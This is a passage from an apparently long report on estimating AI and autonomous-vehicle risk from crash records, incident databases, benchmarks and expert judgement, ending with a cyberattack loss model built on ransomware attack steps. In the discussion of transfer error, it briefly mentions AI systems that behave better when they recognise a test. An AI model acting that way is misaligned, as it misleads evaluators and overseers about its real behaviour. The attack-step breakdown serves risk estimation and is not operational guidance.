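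Waymo's own count of serious injuries may also be incomplete. A crash is counted only if the police report classes an injury as serious or fatal, and Waymo marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Three more cases would double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

Crash rates also depend on whether the analyst counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The average crash in American police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so the country has 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If an analyst compared a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes, a fleet of average safety would look nearly twice as dangerous as other traffic.

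Software changes are harder to allow for. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which narrows the intervals but assumes that miles driven on old software are still evidence about the current software. Recent driving carries more weight, since Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and more than a third of the June 2026 total therefore came from the preceding six months. Even so, if a new release doubled the injury rate over its first 10 million miles, it would add only about seven crashes to the 183, and chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 14. A doubling of the rate of serious injuries, which are much rarer, would be undetectable.

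Zhao and colleagues calculate how far an old version's driving record can support a safety claim about a new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, enough to claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who was certain that the new version is no worse than the old one could make the same claim for it without any further driving. An assessor who was 99% confident of this would need about 19 million clean miles from the new version, and one who was 80% confident would need about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its strict target, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

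The same formula applies when a car moves to a new city. Waymo has some direct evidence from Atlanta, where the road layout and traffic differ from those in its earlier cities. In a June 2026 update, it reported 86% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. For new software, the company relies on tests and a safety case before release, then uses the crash record to check that this process works.

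The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to explain the whole injury reduction, and none of these problems could cause an error nearly that large. But the result does not extend to other companies' cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate over about a million miles, while Cruise's was significantly higher over about three-quarters of a million, so a rate pooled across the two companies would have been inaccurate for both.

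Researchers can check Waymo's figures because the company releases its mileage. NHTSA requires every operator to report crashes but not mileage, and as of December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues knew of no other company that had published both. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses only the federal reports, so it can compare only the mix of crashes, such as the share that happen at intersections. That share would fall if the cars had fewer intersection crashes, but it would also fall if they had the same number at intersections and more elsewhere.

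### Counting incidents without a count of use

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of reported harms, from deepfake fraud to car crashes. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gathers similar accounts in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Neither source records how much people use the systems in question, or how many harms never reach it. The expected number of reports is

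reports = exposure × harm rate × probability of reporting

Suppose people consult a medical chatbot 100 million times in a year. Its advice causes two injuries per million uses, or 200 in total, and 5% of those injuries reach a database, which makes ten reports. The next year there are 20 reports, and each of the four explanations in the table fits that number exactly.

| Explanation for the second year | Uses | Injuries per million uses | Probability of reporting | Reports |
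|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much use | 200 million | 2 | 5% | 20 |
| Twice as much press attention | 100 million | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| A chatbot twice as dangerous | 100 million | 4 | 5% | 20 |
| A safer chatbot, with more use and attention | 400 million | 0.5 | 10% | 20 |

The number of reports depends on the product of the amount of use, the rate of incidents per use, and the probability that an incident is reported. Reports alone can't separate these three quantities, and as with unreported pump failures, collecting more of them would not help. If analysts knew the amount of use, and the probability of reporting were low but steady, they could at least follow the trend in the incident rate. With AI, however, both use and press interest, which affects reporting, can change within months.

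Rough outside information about use and reporting would narrow the range of possible harm rates. If an analyst knew that use had grown by between 50% and 150%, and that the probability of reporting had not fallen and had at most doubled, then a doubling of reports would imply a harm rate between 0.4 and 1.33 times the old one. That range is wide, but it rules out a doubling of the harm rate. Verified reports also set a minimum for the number of people hurt, so 20 verified reports mean that at least 20 people were hurt.

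### Incident counts as public-health surveillance

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyze the AI Incident Database with methods that public-health agencies have long used for incomplete case counts. They adjust the incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. They then use statistical methods to assign each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases are meant to guide policy where analysts cannot estimate an exact rate.

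California requires companies that test driverless cars to report each collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the driverless-car incidents in an AI incident database from 2019 to early 2025. The database had at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month.

The two monthly series had a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell in perfect proportion. Allowing for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was therefore 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

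The mismatch probably arises partly because California's records include minor scrapes, while the database depends on incidents that attract press coverage. The weak correlation means the database was almost useless for tracking the collision rate, but it might still reflect a rise in deaths.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat while the amount of driving grew, so incidents per mile fell. The decline was small enough to be due to chance. Abraham and colleagues take it as a sign that growth in driving, rather than rising danger, explains the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it.

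They propose that panels of experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as one input. To illustrate this, they read the incident reports themselves and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal after an accident in 2023. Two of these matched important shifts in the state's collision records. This is weak support for the proposal, because they already knew the industry's history. A fair test would give the reports to experts who had not seen the collision records and compare several panels' answers. The turning points also mark changes in exposure (how much the companies drove), not in the danger per mile.

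Deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to mileage, and reporting incidents is not mandatory. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 and estimated exposure from the number of users who had starred eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used Google searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for media attention. After these adjustments, the risk signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023.

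The result held when Abraham and colleagues varied the statistical settings, including how quickly old stars lose their weight. Those checks cannot show whether stars are a valid measure of use. A star may come from a curious programmer who never makes a deepfake, and one criminal may produce thousands with a single copy of the tool. Stars are therefore an indicator of exposure, and nobody has observed the linking function that would convert them into a number of deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues accept that their phases describe reporting relative to tool availability, not risk per use.

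### Sorting incident reports by machine

To estimate the rate of a harm, analysts first need reports to be classified by whether they describe that harm and how serious each case was. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, type of risk and the risk level that the European Union's AI Act would assign. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares the model's classifications with human judgement.

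Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then settled their differences to produce an agreed answer. The MIT team compared eight language models' classifications with that answer. The reviewers had often disagreed. Their initial agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the AI Act's risk levels. Several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on severity, cause and broad type of risk, but four of the eight did worse than chance on the AI Act's risk levels.

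The team then had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the language models in the test, suggest clearer instructions for the AI Act classification. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every measure. But the team developed and tested the instructions on the same ten incidents, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other reports. For three of the five classifications, changing the answer for one incident moves the exact agreement rate by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with separate incidents for the final check.

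The comparison also slightly favours the language models. Their answers were scored against one that two people had discussed and corrected, whereas each reviewer was scored against the other's uncorrected first attempt. A language model could therefore exceed the human score without being any more accurate than either reviewer.

The low agreement on severity is the more serious problem for a risk model, because severity directly affects the estimate of harm per event. Two informed readers often rated the severity of the same report differently. Automated sorting can apply one standard to thousands of reports, which makes trends easier to compare, but that standard may still be wrong.

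### Applying an incident to another product

A single incident can still suggest a path to harm that a risk model lacks, as the Davis-Besse report could have done for reactors. But it is hard to judge whether a failure in one AI product could also happen in another. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. They collected 2,034 incidents from a public repository and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products.

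GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, described each product and incident by eight features, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. It also rated the relevance of 50,000 product–incident pairs. Tang and colleagues fitted a formula to those ratings that gives higher scores to pairs with shared features and similar wording. For an email marketing tool, the formula selected a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only wording selected a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

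The researchers tested the formula against the simpler method on 50 products left out of its training data. GPT-4o rated the formula's choice better in 86.2% of comparisons. The rate was nearly the same, 85.3%, on products from the following 20 months, even though the share of products classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%.

These percentages show how well the formula reproduces GPT-4o's relevance judgements, because GPT-4o both produced the training ratings and evaluated the results. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified those judgements. They matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases, which is encouraging, but neither researcher was independent of the project.

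In one study, 21 people with AI experience pointed out conditions that the eight features did not cover. For example, a privacy failure may not apply to a company that already obtains informed consent, or to a country with different laws. Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the way the system failed. GPT-4o then preferred the expanded formula over the simple method in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. The researchers had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the participants' concerns, so the increase does not measure the effect of the new features alone. They acknowledge that recording whether a safeguard exists doesn't establish whether it would stop a particular failure.

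Participants rated their own risk assessments higher after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group and nobody independently judged the assessments. The study also did not check whether the predicted failures later occurred in the products. The system can therefore help an analyst decide which paths to add to a risk model, but its relevance scores are not probabilities.

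## When the evidence does not measure the parameter

For reactor pumps and driverless cars, analysts can count the events whose rate they want to estimate. For most serious AI harms, there are few such events to count, and the available evidence is usually a test score. A score can still change a risk estimate, but only with several added assumptions, and further testing supports only some of those assumptions.

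### From score to risk

Suppose an AI system completes 70% of the tasks in a benchmark of persuasive business emails, and an analyst wants to use that score to revise the invoice-fraud model. The analyst has to reason from the score to the system's underlying capability, then to that capability's effect on a real fraudster, then to a parameter of the model, and finally to the risk.

| Inference | Assumption | How it could fail |
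|---|---|---|
| Score to capability | The tasks are a fair sample of the skill, and the system did its best | The system saw the tasks in training, or testers gave it weaker tools than fraudsters have |
| Capability to effect on a real actor | Fraudsters can obtain the help and it improves their work | Safeguards block them, or their emails were already convincing |
| Effect on an actor to parameter | What helps one fraudster against one clerk holds across all groups and companies | Most groups never adopt the system, or clerks become more suspicious |
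| Parameter to risk | The rest of the risk model is correct | Banks start holding large transfers, so a deceived clerk costs less |

Even inferring capability from a benchmark score is uncertain. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), McGregor, Lu and colleagues examined the public documentation of 26 popular benchmarks. They listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone using it to make a decision, and judged that all 26 carried significant risk in at least one of five areas, such as correctness or how long the results stay valid. These are expert judgements, and when five of the researchers scored the same benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a score may also understate capability, because testers often allow fewer attempts or less computing time than later users will have.

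Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates, which give a mildly offensive reply the same weight as usable instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with sources such as earlier research or industry standards. About four in five test only for risks that researchers already know, and 68% use single exchanges, although real users hold long conversations. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

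Many benchmark designers wanted to compare AI systems, not to provide inputs for risk models, so some of this criticism judges them by a purpose they never had. Analysts still have to fill the gap between what the benchmarks measure and what a risk model requires. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) attribute this gap to the same difference in purpose. Evaluators simplify conditions so that others can reproduce and compare their results, whereas risk modelers need to know what happens when attackers adapt, settings vary and an attack takes many steps. They think AI risk models rely heavily on expert elicitation partly to compensate for evaluations that measure the wrong thing.

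Yu and colleagues work through one complete chain, from a benchmark score to the yearly cost of copyright claims against a company that offers GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They multiply five numbers:

- The system fails on 0.6% of the benchmark's copyright tests.
- About 1% of real queries look like jailbreaks, meaning attempts to get round a system's safeguards.
- About 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action.
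- A medium-sized platform answers 3.6 million queries a year.
- A successful claim costs about $31,600.

The product is roughly $14,000 a year, which they report as an order of magnitude, $10,000. Their weakest number is the 1%. It covers jailbreaks of every kind, but the formula requires the share of queries that are jailbreaks asking for copyrighted text. If one jailbreak in twenty asks for it, the estimate falls to about $700, and improving the benchmark would not reveal the error.

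Differences in exposure can also matter more than differences in benchmark scores. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases about suicide attempts that caused injury. But they estimated that the potential burden of harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. They calculated this burden from survey data and assumed usage, and did not observe actual harm.

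### Transfer error and sampling error

A simple equation separates the errors that more testing reduces from those it leaves alone:

y = θ + d + e

Here y is the experiment's result and θ is the real-world parameter. The transfer error d is the difference between the result the experiment would give with unlimited data and θ. The sampling error e comes from the limited number of people or tasks in the experiment.

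Let θ be the number of percentage points by which AI help raises the chance that a clerk believes a fraudulent email. The analyst's prior for θ is normal with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 10, which puts about 68% probability on values between 0 and 20. In an experiment with volunteers playing clerks, AI help raises the chance from 20% to 40%, so the measured effect, y, is 20 points. But the volunteers have no money at stake and know that they are in a study. The analyst cannot tell whether this makes them more or less gullible than real clerks, and so gives d, the difference between the effect on volunteers and the effect on real clerks, a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points.

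With normal distributions, the posterior has a simple form. If the prior has mean m and variance τ², and the two errors have variances D and E, then

posterior mean = m + (y − m) × τ² / (τ² + D + E)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/(D + E))

A larger experiment reduces E but not D. The table gives the posterior mean and standard deviation of θ, in percentage points, for experiments of three sizes that all find a rise of 20 points.

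| Emails with and without AI help | Standard deviation of e | Posterior if the analyst assumes d = 0 | Posterior if d is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of each | 10 | 15.0 ± 7.1 | 13.3 ± 8.2 |
| 400 of each | 3.2 | 19.1 ± 3.0 | 14.8 ± 7.2 |
| 4,000 of each | 1 | 19.9 ± 1.0 | 15.0 ± 7.1 |

An analyst who ignores transfer error becomes almost certain that the true rise is close to 20 points. If the analyst allows for that error, emails beyond the first few hundred add very little information, and the standard deviation cannot fall below 7.07 points. Forty emails of each kind sent to real clerks, with no transfer error, would give the same precision as an unlimited number sent to volunteers.

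If the analyst expected volunteers to be five points more gullible than clerks, d would have a mean of 5, and the analyst would subtract 5 from the result before updating. Evaluation awareness also belongs in d, because a system that behaves better whenever it recognises a test would shift every result in the same direction.

### The discrepancy term in engineering models

Engineers met this problem when they compared computer simulations with physical measurements. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding an explicit term for the simulation's own faults. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) gives the equation, which in words is

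measurement = simulator output + discrepancy + measurement noise

The analyst estimates the simulator's unknown settings from the measurements. The discrepancy is the error that remains even at the best settings. It can vary with the conditions, and its prior is a distribution over whole curves that expresses how smooth and how large the analyst expects the discrepancy to be.

Suppose a physicist estimates the strength of gravity by fitting a simulation without air resistance to measured fall times. The ball takes 2.10 seconds to fall 20 metres, but would take 2.02 seconds without air. Without a discrepancy term, the physicist will conclude that gravity is 9.07 metres per second squared instead of the true 9.81, and further drops will only make the wrong answer look more certain. With a discrepancy term, the measurements also fit the true value of gravity plus a delay of 0.08 seconds.

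But they fit both explanations equally well. As *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) explains, many combinations of setting and discrepancy produce the same measurements. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) notes that the prior for the discrepancy can therefore keep influencing the estimated settings, however many measurements are taken. The physicist can learn more by adding outside knowledge, such as a prior in which air always slows the ball. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) lists such expert information among the remedies.

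*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) reports that the method predicts measurements more reliably than it estimates settings. The physicist may never learn the strength of gravity from these drops but could still predict the fall time from 15 metres, because the two faults cancel in the prediction.

In AI risk modelling, the benchmark or trial takes the place of the simulator, and the fall times correspond to real frauds or attacks. The method assumes that somebody has measured some of these. Without those measurements, the discrepancy term is still a useful statement of uncertainty, but the analyst has to assume its size.

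### Learning the transfer error from paired cases

The volunteer experiment measures only the sum θ + d. A true rise of 20 points with no transfer error would produce the same result as a true rise of 5 points with a transfer error of 15. The posterior mean of 15 in the table above therefore depends on what the analyst assumed about d. It falls halfway between the prior mean and the result only because the analyst gave θ and d equal prior uncertainty.

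To separate the two, analysts need paired cases, where they know both the test result and the real outcome. Suppose researchers had run the same volunteer experiment on five earlier AI systems, and company records later showed how much each one had helped fraudsters. Suppose the experiment had overstated the rise by 12, 6, 9, 3 and 10 points. The average overstatement would be 8 points, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

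For a sixth system with a result of 20 points, the analyst would subtract 8 and allow about 3.9 points of uncertainty for the transfer error. This is slightly more than 3.5 because five cases give only an estimate of the average error. With 4,000 emails of each kind, the posterior for θ is about 11.7 ± 3.7. Without the five pairs, the uncertainty could not have fallen below 7.07, however many volunteers took part, so the pairs nearly halve it. The calculation is somewhat optimistic, since five cases also give only a rough idea of how much the transfer error varies.

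Medical researchers use the same kind of evidence when they measure a quick outcome in place of a slow one. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a "surrogate endpoint", such as a cholesterol level that stands in for heart disease. Researchers can establish that a marker predicts a disease only in a study that measures both. Even then, the relationship may not last, because once cholesterol becomes the accepted marker, companies sell products that lower it directly, and patients' cholesterol levels no longer have the same causes as in the original study. A benchmark score can similarly stop indicating what it once did if developers train their systems for the benchmark.

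By the time records show what one system did in the real world, the analyst may need an estimate for its successor. The older system's paired experimental and real-world results are still useful if the transfer error comes mostly from the experiment, for example because the volunteers had nothing to lose. They are less useful if the error depends on the system, as it would if only the newer one recognised tests. Where no paired results exist, analysts have to rely on experts for the linking function, as in the main cyberattack models, and the experts' judgement then includes a guess about the transfer error.

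### Carrying a result to another population

Sometimes the analyst knows why the experiment differs from the real world and can correct for the difference. Suppose 60% of the volunteers had no training in spotting fraud, compared with 20% of real clerks. AI help raises the chance of belief by 30 points among untrained people and by 5 among trained people. The average increase is 20 points for the volunteers (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5) and 10 for the clerks (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5). The 10-point transfer error comes entirely from the mix of people, so reweighting by training removes it.

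Pearl and Bareinboim give the general formula. If x is the treatment, y the outcome and z a characteristic such as training, then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The sum runs over all values of z. The expression do(x) means that researchers imposed the treatment, as in a randomised trial, and the asterisk marks the population of interest. The effect within each group comes from the trial. The size of each group comes from the population of interest, where no experiment is needed.

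The formula is valid only if the effect within each group is the same in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim show such assumptions in a selection diagram, a graph of causes and effects with an extra arrow pointing to every variable whose causes may differ between the two populations. In the fraud example, one extra arrow would point to training. An analyst who draws no extra arrow to the clerk's decision assumes that a trained clerk and a trained volunteer respond alike. If the analyst doubts this and adds the arrow, reweighting the trial cannot give the answer, and the analyst needs data on real clerks.

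The right correction also depends on why the populations differ, which the data may not show. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know its effect in New York, where people's language skills are different. Language skill doesn't change the treatment's effect, but it varies with age, which does, and nobody has recorded anyone's age. The data are therefore consistent with two explanations. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, but if New Yorkers are older, it may need correcting.

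Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Lists of limitations in AI evaluations are often like this. An analyst can't calculate anything from a warning that results "may not generalise", but somebody could check a specific claim, such as that trained clerks and trained volunteers respond alike. The method's weakness is that someone must already know enough to draw the diagram. Attackers hide their skills and methods, so analysts often don't know the effect within each group of attackers or the size of the groups.

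### Discounting older data

Analysts may have plenty of data about an earlier AI system and little about the current one. A power prior includes the old data at reduced weight. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, define it as

prior for the new analysis ∝ L(θ | old data)^a₀ × π₀(θ)

L is the likelihood of the old data, and π₀ is the prior from before anyone collected them. The weight a₀ ranges from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which counts them the same as new data.

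Suppose clerks believed 40 of 100 emails written by last year's AI system and 12 of 20 written by this year's. If we give the old record a weight of 0.25, it counts as 10 successes in 25 attempts. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally plausible, the estimated success rate for the new system is 49%. It would be 59% without the old data and 43% if the old data had full weight.

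The main difficulty is choosing the weight. Ibrahim and colleagues used the method on two trials of interferon for melanoma. The trials had the same design and enrolled the same kind of patient. In the first, untreated patients died at about 1.3 times the rate of treated ones, but in the second there was no difference. They compared the patients' characteristics and the results, found that the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and concluded that the trials were compatible enough to combine. Overlap is a lenient test when both ranges are wide. If it is doubtful whether even two nearly identical trials should be combined, combining data on two different AI systems is harder to justify.

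*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that learning the weight from the data, by giving a₀ its own prior, works poorly in common models. With a flat prior, the average weight rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, even if the old and new data agree perfectly and both are unlimited. *ANPP* (2024), which proposes a modified version, describes the opposite problem, in which any difference between the two data sets, however small, drives the weight to zero as the amount of data grows. One old and one new data set also provide only a single comparison, which is little evidence of how much AI systems differ in general. Ibrahim and colleagues prefer to fix the weight at the value that fits best.

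Discounting also does not correct bias. If volunteers always overstate the effect by 10 points, a weight of 0.25 makes their results less influential but leaves them centred on the wrong value. An analyst who knows the direction of the error should correct for it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Averaging several experiments does not reduce a transfer error they all share. Suppose four experiments each used thousands of volunteers and found a rise of 20 points. If their transfer errors were independent, errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel, and the posterior for θ would be about 18 ± 4.5. But if all four used volunteers with nothing at stake, they share one transfer error, and the posterior stays at 15 ± 7.1, the same as after one very large experiment.

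Most cases lie in between. If every pair of experiments has transfer errors with correlation ρ, then k of them are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent experiments. With a correlation of 0.5, four are worth 1.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only two. A test with a different design, such as sending harmless fake invoices to real companies that have agreed to it, would therefore add more than another group of volunteers.

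Using expert judgement can also lead analysts to count the same evidence twice. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed estimates without evaluations or incidents to calibrate on. If an expert has already raised an estimate because of a benchmark score, an analyst who then updates that estimate with the same score has used it twice. Nuclear analysts avoid the equivalent mistake by removing a plant's own failures from the industry data before they update. AI analysts would need to record what evidence each expert had seen before giving an estimate.

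Parameters can also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it from security software. Suppose an attack needs both steps, and the analyst thinks each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the two chances are unrelated, the attack's average chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they are always both high or both low, it is the average of 1% and 25%, or 13%. In the second case, assuming independence would understate the expected harm by almost a third.

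Modelling every dependence quickly becomes impractical as a risk model grows. Five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Each correlation is another number to estimate with little data. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to keep risk models small.

### Choosing the next experiment

An experiment is worth its cost if it could lead someone to make a better decision. The analyst above gave even odds that the clerk's chance of believing an AI-written email is 0.2 or 0.4. With 3,000 attempts a year, the expected loss is $4.5 million if the chance is 0.2 and $9 million if it is 0.4. Suppose telephone checks would cost $3 million a year and would prevent the extra $4.5 million loss if the chance is 0.4, but save nothing if it is 0.2. At even odds, the checks would save $2.25 million a year on average, which is less than they cost. They become worth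 buying once the probability that the chance is 0.4 exceeds two-thirds.

An available benchmark gives a high score 60% of the time if the true chance is 0.4, and 40% of the time if it is 0.2. A high score would raise the probability that the true chance is 0.4 from 50% to 60%, which is still below the two-thirds needed to justify buying the checks. Nobody would buy them whatever the score, so even a free benchmark would not help with this decision. If the benchmark is weak because of transfer error, adding more tasks will not improve it.

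A field trial with real clerks gives the right answer 90% of the time. A high result would raise the probability to 90%. The checks would then save $4.05 million on average and cost $3 million, a gain of $1.05 million. Because a high result has a 50% chance, the most anyone should pay for the trial to improve one year's decision is half of that gain, or $525,000. A perfect experiment would be worth $750,000.

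Few AI risk models include such a calculation. Jackson and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies each parameter and sees how much the estimated risk changes. If large changes to a parameter barely affect the result, errors in that parameter matter less. This is a good way to rule out experiments, but it can't identify the best one, because a parameter may strongly affect the estimated risk even when no affordable experiment would change the decision, as with the benchmark here.

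An experiment that measures transfer error also improves later estimates. Running the volunteer experiment on an old AI system whose real effects are already on record would give the analyst an experimental result paired with a known real effect. The analyst could use that pair when estimating the effects of every system tested the same way afterwards, even though the experiment would reveal nothing new about the old system.

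### Validation and updating without observed outcomes

Flood modellers can check their predictions against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers have no such records for catastrophes that have not happened, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose. The workshop did not resolve this, but participants suggested testing parts of a risk model separately. For example, an uplift trial could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one step of an attack. Analysts could compare the result with the value already in the risk model before using it to update that value. If they updated first, they could no longer use the result to test the model's prediction. The trial would still have its own transfer error, so a match would be stronger evidence that the model is right about the trial than that it is right about real attacks.

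Participants also favoured building several risk models with different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between the models should increase confidence, and that models with very different loss estimates may still rank safeguards in the same order. Agreement is most informative if the models use different evidence. If their numbers all come from the same benchmark and the same few experts, they share a transfer error, as the four volunteer experiments did. The paper cites weather forecasting, where analysts weight each model by its past accuracy, but weather forecasters can check their predictions every day.

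Deployment records may be most useful for showing when to review a risk model. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the assumption behind every parameter, along with the evidence for it and the confidence it deserves. Incident databases, intelligence about attackers and logs of how people use AI systems could then show which assumptions no longer hold. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update. They generally preferred to update when the evidence changes, for example after the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, rather than only on a fixed schedule. Checking assumptions takes less data than estimating a rate, since one well-documented attack can disprove an assumption that no attacker uses a certain method. But it depends on someone having access to the logs and a duty to act on them, which the participants left as an open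 governance question.

The baseline may also become harder to estimate. Incident records seldom show whether the attacker used AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect attacks made without AI to become hard to identify as it spreads into ordinary tools. Analysts would then have no current real-world comparison group. They might have to estimate the baseline from an experiment too, by recruiting people to attempt the tasks without AI.

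## Cyberattacks: from benchmark scores to expected losses

Analysts can roughly estimate what cybercrime costs without AI from data on victims, ransom payments and repair bills. They have far less data on how much AI help changes that cost, so SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, used expert judgement to estimate the effect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models that turn scores on two hacking benchmarks into an expected yearly loss in dollars.

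### Choosing nine kinds of attack

The team picked nine combinations of attacker type, target type and method to model. It graded attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 (a hobbyist) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | Small firm or regional bank | Phishing, then an altered invoice |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Organisation with sensitive data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
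| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| Syndicate of about ten (OC3) | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flooding a service with traffic |
| Syndicate of about ten (OC3) | Small enterprise | Ransomware |
| Syndicate of about ten (OC3) | Large enterprise | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
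| Leading cyber institution (OC4) | Major electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top state unit (OC5) | Weapons contractor | Espionage with malware that rewrites itself |

The team favoured attacks with precedent and kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the share of scenarios that show uplift is weak evidence of how often AI helps attackers in general.

### The baseline for ransomware against a small enterprise

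Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In this scenario, the criminals first copy the files and also threaten to publish them. They rent the ransomware from a larger group and break in through an unpatched flaw in internet-facing software. The victim has 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

No register of such groups exists, so Murray and colleagues estimated their number by starting from an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person syndicates, that 40% of those attack firms of this size, that 40% of those use both encryption and data theft, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

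They settled on 200 attempts per group per year after considering three rough figures. A group's working hours would allow about 150, records of successful attacks implied about 350, and an income of one paid ransom a month would require about 400.

They then divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts hackers' actions into 14 tactics. They included a tactic only if failing at it would stop the attack. Two preparatory tactics always succeed in this scenario, which leaves nine uncertain steps.

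| Step | Probability of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the flaw to get in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find valuable files and systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
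| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |
| All nine | 6.4% | |

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and, on average, $165,000 in ransom, because about 30% of victims pay and the mean payment is about $550,000. With the loss rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Several of these inputs are fragile. The team got the $550,000 by multiplying a survey figure of $106,000 by the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier edition of the survey. As a check, the team extended the implied ransom income to all affiliates and got $600 million a year, close to a published global total of $813 million for 2024. But ransoms make up only a fifth of the loss per attack, and the check doesn't test the recovery cost.

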